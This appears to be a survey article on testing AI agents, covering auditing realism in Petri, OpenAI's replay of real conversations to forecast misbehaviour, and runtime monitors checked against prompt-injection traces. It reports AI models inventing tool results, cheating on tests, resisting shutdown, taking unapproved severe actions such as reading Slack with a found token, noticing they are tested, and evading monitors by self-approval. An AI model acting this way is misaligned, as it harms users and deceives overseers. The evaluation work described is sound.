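Suppose Petri's auditor invents 20 hurried customers, and the airline's agent cancels without asking in six of the conversations. The airline now knows the failure is possible, but it can't conclude that 30% of hurried customers would encounter it, because the auditor designed the conversations to provoke it. Anthropic agrees that the absolute scores mean little, since they depend on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour, and recommends using them to compare models. Individual findings are also useful without a rate, because a developer can read the trace and decide whether the behaviour is acceptable. To estimate how common the behaviour is, a tester needs test cases closer to real use, such as the real conversations in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation.

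Petri struggles to measure even how often a target misbehaves in one scenario, because the auditor invents new details in every run. To address this, the Gemini study had models write and review a blueprint before the audit, describing the files, tools, system prompt and user in detail. The researchers audited Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16 scenarios, running each one five times with a blueprint and five times without. Without a blueprint, the five runs were more like different audits on the same topic, whereas using one kept the files nearly the same each time, so differences between runs came mostly from the target's choices.

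None of the 160 audits contained a clear case of sabotage, but five runs per scenario are too few to reliably detect a rare behaviour. If a target misbehaves in 5% of runs, there is a 77% chance that it will behave well in all five.

The target said that it seemed to be in a test or a mock environment in three audits, all without blueprints. If blueprints made no difference, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three cases came from audits without blueprints, and a one in four chance that all three came from the same group, with or without blueprints.

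### Making the scenarios look real

Souly and colleagues separate two reasons a target may suspect it is being tested. The environment may look fake, for example because a tool returns implausible data, or the task may be one that hardly anyone would give a model in practice. Better simulation helps only with the first. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell traces from the institute's version of Petri apart from real ones only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests. This matters less if the same task would arouse suspicion in real use, because the target would behave similarly in both.

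Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, turned this comparison into a score. A judge model reads one trace from an audit and one from real use, and decides which is real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. In one set of audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a program with an impossible test that the user had forbidden it to change. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, and Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as before.

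The same materials hardly helped in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, and the win rate stayed near zero. It rose to 15.0% when the researchers rewrote the seed in more detail, and to 19.3% when they also added the materials. Dramatic situations may look like tests no matter how good the simulation is. Kissane and colleagues found that the judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests.

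Ahlqvist and colleagues use the target to improve the scenario, in a method called critique refinement. The auditor drafts four versions of its next action, and a copy of the target explains what makes each one look like a test. The auditor revises each version twice, and the copy picks the most realistic result. The table shows the effect on 149 of Petri's seeds.

| Target | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Score for concerning behaviour |
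|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

All four targets could still recognise most audits. The measured gains in realism may also be too high, because the target model both chose the most realistic actions and judged the finished traces. The researchers' summary, *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, mentions early experiments in which other judges also found an improvement. Making the audits more realistic also made them drift from their seeds, most of all with GPT-5.5. For a similar amount of computing, a longer audit with many branches turned up more concerning behaviour, but in less realistic scenarios.

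For coding agents, the same team built DISH, which runs the target model inside the software people normally use it through, such as Claude Code. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, that software supplies the system prompt and tools, so the auditor doesn't have to invent them. On 24 coding seeds, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were too small to distinguish from chance. The rate at which targets mentioned being tested stayed about the same.

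An unrealistic audit can make a model look better than it is, by making it more cautious, or worse, by pushing it into behaviour that ordinary work would never provoke. With critique refinement, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, which it had refused when the auditor stated them bluntly. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in the standard audits consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, provoked by extreme situations that the realistic versions no longer contained. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite Gram, a similar tool for auditing Gemini agents, whose developers found that realistic environments and less nudging reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing.

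## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which the company described in June 2026, uses real conversations to estimate how often a model will fail after release. Petri can't estimate this because its scenarios are invented. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has it continue old ChatGPT conversations and counts how often it misbehaves. This rate is a forecast, which OpenAI can check by counting again once the model is in use.

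### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the current model's reply.
2. Have the new model, the candidate, write the next reply.
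3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and count how often it occurs in the simulated replies. This rate is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the candidate, apply the same grading prompts to its real conversations and compare the rates.

Suppose the airline wants to replace the model behind its agent. It could take a conversation from last month, cut it off after the customer writes that she can no longer travel on Friday, and let the new model reply. If the new agent cancels the booking straight away, it has broken the confirmation rule. The airline doesn't have to invent customers, and in a random sample of conversations, hurried and hesitant customers appear about as often as they do in practice.

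The method replaces only one reply. If the airline cuts the conversation off later, after the customer has written "fine, as long as there's no fee", the conversation already contains the old agent's question, so the test can't show whether the new agent would have asked it. The method also can't show how customers would react to the new agent. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

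GPT-5 Thinking, a language model, grades the simulated replies before release and the real ones after. The forecast therefore counts as accurate if GPT-5 Thinking flags about the same share of replies in both sets. If it wrongly flags the same share of harmless replies in each, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too high.

### Predicting the direction of change

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. The study tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of unsafe or disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing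 the results of a tool call.

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. This test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three launches. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

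These figures overstate the simulation's advantage. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concern extremist content, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the difficult prompts got seven. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the difficult prompts got nine right and the simulation eight. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation got 20 right (74%) and the difficult prompts 16 (59%). These totals are a better guide to how far to trust a forecast, because a developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot.

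Nine of the 13 large changes also come from launches that the researchers analysed in retrospect. The other four come from GPT-5.4. The simulation was correct on all four, and the difficult prompts were correct on two.

### No better than assuming that nothing changes

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They later made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was in use by then, but the team did not look at the real rates until the next day. The main results use the April forecasts.

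The table shows seven of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies from Williams and colleagues.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
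| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the launches. A behaviour with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast at about 7 or 15 per 100,000. Forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this mostly shows that the simulation separates common behaviours from rare ones, which the previous model's rates would probably do too.

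The researchers therefore compared the simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast rate p by

−(1/N) · [K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)],

where N is the number of real replies and K is the number that the judge flagged. A lower score is better, and a forecast scores badly if it makes a behaviour look much rarer than it turns out to be. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

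Common behaviours influence this average more than rare ones, and three behaviours largely decided it. The simulation did much better than the no-change assumption on tool results, but much worse on untrue facts and calculator hacking. Without untrue facts, the simulation would have been ahead on average. The researchers had originally registered GPT-5.2's rate for untrue facts as 74 instead of 267.7, a copying error that made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Before they corrected it, the p-value was 0.20.

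The simulation did better on the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer to the real rate than an assumption of no change did on eight of them, compared with three of the other nine. However, this split favours the simulation, because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly where the change was large.

The simulation also gave better estimates than the difficult prompts for six of nine behaviours, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results. With the forecasts registered before release, the p-value was 0.13.

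### How a 21-fold error arose

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast suggested that GPT-5.4 had almost stopped doing this, but the real rate was 21 times higher than forecast and three times GPT-5.2's.

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in ChatGPT. To separate the two, the researchers later had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. If the replay were perfect, the simulated rate would match the real one, apart from chance. Let r(A→B) be the rate when model A replays conversations from model B, and r(A) the real rate for model A. Then

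r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures the effect of the replay environment. They can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below. Across all 20 behaviours, using older conversations alone caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking error.

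Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. They don't say which difference suppressed calculator hacking. Later results suggest that the replay has improved. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. Several of the errors for other misbehaviour were still too large to be due to chance.

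Improving the replay changed the software so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only one of these launches for which the researchers had fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcome and then checked them.

Using more recent conversations might reduce the remaining error. Misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods.

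Calculator hacking was also the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of in ChatGPT during these launches. It began with GPT-5.1, and their automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release. This is only one success, and it involved a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations contain few of the cues that give tests away. To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 real conversations, simulated ones and conventional tests. Another copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete run and decided whether it was a test. Separate monitors read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) or was thinking about how someone would grade or monitor it.

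| Runs | Detector labels them a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

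The detector relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Its labels show whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it reasons about being tested while working. The detector labelled nearly all the AIME runs as tests, but the model reasoned about grading or monitoring in only 1.46% of them.

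In this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. An unreleased model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the difference in style. The low rates for GPT-5.2 therefore may not hold for an unreleased model.

### Agents whose tools change things

Replaying a conversation is harder when the agent has used tools. Suppose the airline replays last month's cancellation with its live booking system. The new agent looks up the booking and finds that it no longer exists, because the old agent cancelled it. If the new agent then cancels another booking by mistake, a real customer loses it, and the test has caused the kind of harm it was meant to forecast.

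A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a run, and many of them depend on files or network services that have changed since. Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, GPT-5.5 replayed the last turn of each, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools with four aids:

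- the original run, so that an identical tool call could get an identical response, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

The researchers measured realism much as in the Petri audits, by giving GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending of the same run and asking it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, about what guessing would give.

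The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds and also strengthened the judge, so a different judge might detect more differences. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated run won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The original run's tool calls are also less useful to the simulator when the new model takes a very different route, because few of them match the new model's calls. The runs came only from traffic for which OpenAI could recover the full code.

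A simulated tool response can look realistic and still be wrong. *Gecko* (2026), which also uses a language model to simulate tools, measured how simulation affects a judge that decides whether an agent has completed its task. The judge correctly identified 96.7% of successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failed runs with either. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often when replaying its own coding runs as it had in the originals, which is better evidence that OpenAI's simulation works than how realistic the responses look.

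If the airline keeps backups, it could restore a copy of its booking database as it stood before the conversation and let the agent work on that, instead of having a model simulate the booking system. It would still have to simulate outside services, such as the bank that pays the refunds.

### Forecasts for newer coding agents

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used the method to compare it with GPT-5.5 on internal coding tasks. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe actions more often. These are actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. This supports the method, but OpenAI published no figures for the increases in real use, and some of the replayed conversations came from an early version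 of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 replayed coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe actions in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). If both models were equally likely to be flagged, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. In one flagged run, the user had asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's access token and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

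Astra may have behaved better partly because it identified the runs as possible tests. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This check can't rule out awareness that didn't appear in Astra's written reasoning. OpenAI puts more weight on the 42.6% realism result, because several models had produced the original traffic.

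The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's, because it relied on the models' written reasoning and OpenAI reports that Astra's is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. The most destructive actions are usually visible without the reasoning, but a monitor could miss subtler ones, such as deliberately poor work. Missed misbehaviour could therefore account for part of the fall in flags.

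### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each replay 100,000 of them. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, replaying WildChat correctly predicted which would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

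Individual forecasts can be much further off. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two more OpenAI models and found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. WildChat contains few agentic conversations. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Even so, replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one.

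Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the judge, the average error for misbehaviour other than disallowed content rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors roughly tripled for one behaviour, concealed uncertainty, where the model presents something as certain although it has doubts.

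Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models had published Petri scores, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This is surprising because WildChat is mostly ordinary chat. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when more is at stake, or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as complying too readily or making things up. The researchers don't know which explanation is right.

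An OpenAI model judged all the replies in this ranking, which may have favoured OpenAI's own models, though a second OpenAI judge produced almost the same order. A larger problem is that outsiders can't check the forecasts they make from WildChat, because only the developer can measure the real rate. OpenAI has made this check for its own models, but nobody has shown that WildChat predicts the rates of other companies' models equally well, and all its conversations were with older OpenAI models.

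### Rare failures

A replay can find only failures that occur in its sample. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of a million is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. It would take about 30 million conversations to raise this to 95%. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures every day.

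OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one case of a behaviour that rare. But one case gives only a rough idea of the rate, and the search for new misbehaviour may overlook it. The researchers searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies after release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. That conclusion assumes the search notices anything that occurs at least ten times, and their only evidence for this is calculator hacking.

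Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for this. Suppose that one airline conversation in 1,000 involves a customer with several bookings who changes her mind. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of these conversations. The airline could instead pick out 1,000 of them. If the agent cancels the wrong booking in 50 of the 1,000 (5%), these conversations add 0.005 percentage points (5% × 0.1%) to the overall failure rate, or one failure per 20,000 conversations.

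This works only if the airline guesses correctly which conversations are risky. It also can't find failures that depend on something new. If the next agent can rebook passengers on other airlines and the old one couldn't, few of last month's customers will have asked for it, so the airline will have to write its own tests for that feature.

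## Runtime monitoring: checking temporal rules against recorded agent runs

A runtime monitor checks every real run as it happens, so it can catch a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of old conversations would probably miss. A pre-release test uses inputs that someone chose, and its result is a forecast about later runs, whereas a monitor checks the current run on inputs from customers. However, the monitor has to return a verdict quickly, based only on the events so far.

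Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, distinguishes two ways of connecting a monitor to an agent. If the monitor only receives a copy of each event, it can raise an alarm, but the agent may already have cancelled the booking. To prevent the cancellation, the software has to hold the tool call until the monitor has checked it. Developers can also run a monitor over recorded traces, which is too late to prevent anything in those runs but shows how often a rule would have raised an alarm. Some monitors read a model's reasoning, so they depend on that reasoning being visible. That visibility is becoming less reliable, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

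### Writing the order of events as a formula

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order of events. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a version for runs that come to an end. In it, G φ means that φ holds at every step, and F φ means that φ holds now or at some later step. Other versions add operators that look back, such as O φ ("once"), which means that φ holds now or held at some earlier step. The rule that every destructive action needs an earlier approval then becomes

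G ∀b [destructive(b) → O approved(b)].

At every step and for every item b, if the agent does something destructive to b, someone must already have approved it for b. For the airline, b is a booking and cancelling it is destructive. Suppose that a customer has two bookings, A and B, and consider two runs:

- Run 1: lookup(A), lookup(B), approved(A), destructive(A)
- Run 2: lookup(A), lookup(B), approved(A), destructive(B)

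The first three steps satisfy the rule in both runs, because the agent has not yet destroyed anything. At step 4 of run 1, the monitor searches the earlier steps for approved(A) and finds it at step 3. At step 4 of run 2, it searches for approved(B), finds nothing and raises an alarm. Both runs would satisfy a rule that required only some earlier approval, without the variable b.

The airline's full rule, which a team could also check before release, requires that the customer has not withdrawn her agreement. The operator S ("since") expresses this:

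G ∀b [destructive(b) → (¬withdrawn(b) S approved(b))].

The part in round brackets means the approval came earlier and no withdrawal has followed it. Some versions of temporal logic also support time limits. For example, O[0,24] approved(b) requires an approval no more than 24 hours old.

A monitor can't detect violations of some rules early enough to stop the agent. For example, the rule G [cancelled → F refunded] requires the agent to eventually pay a refund after every cancellation. The refund may still come while the conversation continues, so the monitor can't report a violation until the conversation ends. Xiao and colleagues' system blocks an action only if no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule. If the rule sets a deadline, such as a refund within ten steps, the monitor can detect a violation as soon as the deadline passes.

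### Replaying AgentDojo and STAC through MonPoly

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested such rules on attacks recorded by other researchers, without running any agents themselves. They used MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic with variables and time limits. Their main traces came from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. These included 6,680 runs with an attack, which succeeded in 1,931 of them, and 123 harmless runs. The researchers also used the 483 attacks in *STAC* (2025), each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually but cause harm together. On average, these attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time.

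Each of the five general rules requires approval before one class of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending information out, or changing a device or its settings. A program assigns tools to these classes by words in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer". It counts a call to a tool with a name like "confirm" as an approval.

| Traces | Flagged by at least one rule |
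|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| STAC attack chains, at the final harmful step | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, with a median lead of one call. In another 17.7%, it came at that call, which is early enough to block the call if the software holds it until the monitor has checked it. The remaining 29.9% raised no alarm.

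The 52.4% probably overstates how useful the early warnings are. An attacked run also includes the user's own task, and the rules flag many harmless tasks, so an early alarm may be about an email the user asked for rather than the attack. In STAC, where the harm is concentrated in the last step, the rules raised an alarm before that step in only 11.8% of the chains.

### Why the rules mostly detected risky types of action

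In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so none of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs that Kekatos and colleagues checked contains an approval. The condition "no earlier approval" is therefore always true, and the rules flag every action of a risky type, whether or not the user wanted it. A list of suspicious tool names would give the same results. In the banking tasks, where ordinary work involves moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

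The few apparent approvals in STAC may not come from the user. In one attack chain, the agent calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes something, and the monitor raises no alarm. Ferrando warns that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. The same applies to a confirmation tool that the agent can call without asking anyone.

Neither dataset records when events happened, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test time limits. In one log, MonPoly accepts data sent out 12 hours after the user consented but raises an alarm for data sent out 48 hours after consent. This shows that MonPoly applies the limit correctly, but not how often agents exceed such limits in practice.

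Approvals are much more common in τ-bench, where the agent has to ask the customer before changing the database. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. Rules that require an approval would be more informative there, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks to detect. Customers also give permission in their own words, which a program would have to interpret before it could check the rule.

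The results also depend on how the program classifies tools. It initially identified acknowledgement tools by the letters "ack", which also matched "Slack". Inviting someone to Slack therefore counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in the run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. Classifying 54 tools by hand raised detection to 79.9%, but the share of harmless runs flagged also rose, to 43.9%.

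Rules about the order of tool calls miss some kinds of harm. Kekatos and colleagues also checked the rules against R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a leaked secret, which the rules don't examine.

### Rules about where a value came from

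Even without approvals, a trace may show where the agent found an account number or an email address. Consider two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier listed in the past transactions. In the attack, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. The tool calls are the same, but this rule separates the two runs:

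G ∀p [transfer(p) → O known(p)],

where known(p) means that payee p has appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data.

In the banking tasks, the general rule about moving money flagged 11 of 25 harmless runs and detected 79.2% of successful attacks, while the payee rule flagged 6 harmless runs and detected 70.0% of successful attacks. In the office tasks, a rule about emails to unknown recipients reduced the harmless runs flagged from 7 of 46 to 5, and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

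These samples are small, but the reductions also appear in runs with other models. Across all the models in AgentDojo's records, the payee rule removed alarms from 75 of 700 harmless banking runs, and the recipient rule removed them from 37 of 1,376 harmless office runs. The very low p-values reported for these reductions add little, because each new rule flags only some of what the old one flagged and so could not have raised the number of alarms.

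The two rules had a smaller effect when combined with the other general rules, because harmless runs often trigger several rules. Across all tasks and models, the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, while the detection rate barely changed, from 69.9% to 69.4%. Verdicts based on a value's source are reliable only if outsiders cannot alter the underlying trace data.

### One true alarm in 420

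AgentDojo contains far more attacks than an airline would normally face. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is a successful attack. Let p be this share, d the share of successful attacks that the monitor flags, and f the share of all other runs that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)) = (0.701 × 0.001) / (0.701 × 0.001 + 0.293 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0024,

or about one in 420. An airline with 10,000 runs a day would have ten successful attacks. The monitor would flag seven of them and raise about 2,900 false alarms. Because Kekatos and colleagues had only 123 harmless runs, the 95% interval for their false-alarm rate runs from 22.0% to 37.8%. The share of correct alarms could therefore be anywhere from about one in 315 to one in 540.

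Catching more attacks would hardly raise the share of correct alarms. Even if the monitor flagged every attack, only about one alarm in 290 would be correct. At the present detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.07% for half the alarms to be correct. On the banking tasks, the payee rule raises the share of correct alarms from about one in 560 to one in 340.

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions. With 2,900 false alarms a day, even review would be a heavy burden. The airline's own false-alarm rate could be much lower if its software recorded each customer's agreement, because the monitor would then not flag approved cancellations. Measuring the improvement would take a dataset with both approvals and attacks, which neither AgentDojo nor τ-bench provides.

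### Monitors that act during the run

When a monitor blocks actions, false alarms leave tasks unfinished. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules with three parts. The trigger is an event, such as a bank transfer. The check is a condition, such as the recipient not being a family member. The enforcement is the response, which may be to stop the agent, ask the user, take a prepared action or have the model reconsider.

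The researchers tested AgentSpec on agents that run code or do simulated household tasks, and on self-driving software. The household agent completed up to 78.6% of the hazardous tasks in a category, such as those likely to break something, without AgentSpec and none with it. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. AgentSpec prevented every traffic violation in eight driving scenarios. It flagged 333 programs that the coding agent was about to run, 58 of which the researchers judged harmless.

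Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests. The perfect household score therefore shows that AgentSpec can block hazards its rules cover, but not how it would handle an unlisted hazard.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each proposed tool call against the earlier calls and the current database. Under one of its rules, the agent may open an order only after identifying the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C rejects it before it runs and has the model generate another.

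Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks with five models, and report 100% conformance with its rules. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93.0% of shop runs and 70.0% of airline runs. In 17 additional shop tasks where the customer wanted something forbidden, Sonnet 4.5 carried out the request 29.4% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

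Agent-C also raised Sonnet 4.5's success rate on ordinary tasks. Success required following the rules as well as solving the task, so part of the gain may come from unguarded runs that solved the task but were scored as failures for breaking a rule.

Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, using the open model Qwen3-32B and writing the AgentSpec rules themselves. AgentSpec reached 84.1% conformance in the shop and 79.3% at the airline. Agent-C had a higher success rate than AgentSpec in the shop (53.3% versus 37.4%) but a slightly lower one at the airline (35.8% versus 38.7%).

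ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to intervene before an agent breaks a rule. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard describes each moment by a few facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. In the example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, which gives a probability of 16.8%.

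ProbGuard combines these probabilities to estimate the chance that the rest of the run will stay safe. If the chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The table compares all three monitors, but its rows come from different tasks and models, so the results can't be used to rank them.

| Monitor and test | Unsafe or rule-breaking runs, without and with it | Task success, without and with it | Delay |
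|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household tasks | Up to 78.6% in a category, 0% | 58.6%, 54.3% (safe tasks) | About 1 ms per check |
| Agent-C, shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0%, 0% | 76.5%, 80.5% | 480 s per task instead of 333 s (Qwen3-32B) |
| Agent-C, airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0%, 0% | 42.0%, 43.5% | Same measurement as for the shop |
| ProbGuard, household tasks, stops the agent | 40.6%, 2.6% | 59.4%, 10.4% | Under 50 ms per decision |
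| ProbGuard, household tasks, warns the agent | 40.6%, 14.1% | 59.4%, 47.7% | Under 50 ms, plus the model's new reply |

Both ProbGuard rows use a threshold of 90%. Stopping the agent prevents more harm than warning it, but the agent then finishes hardly any tasks. A warning gives the agent a chance to turn off the stove and carry on.

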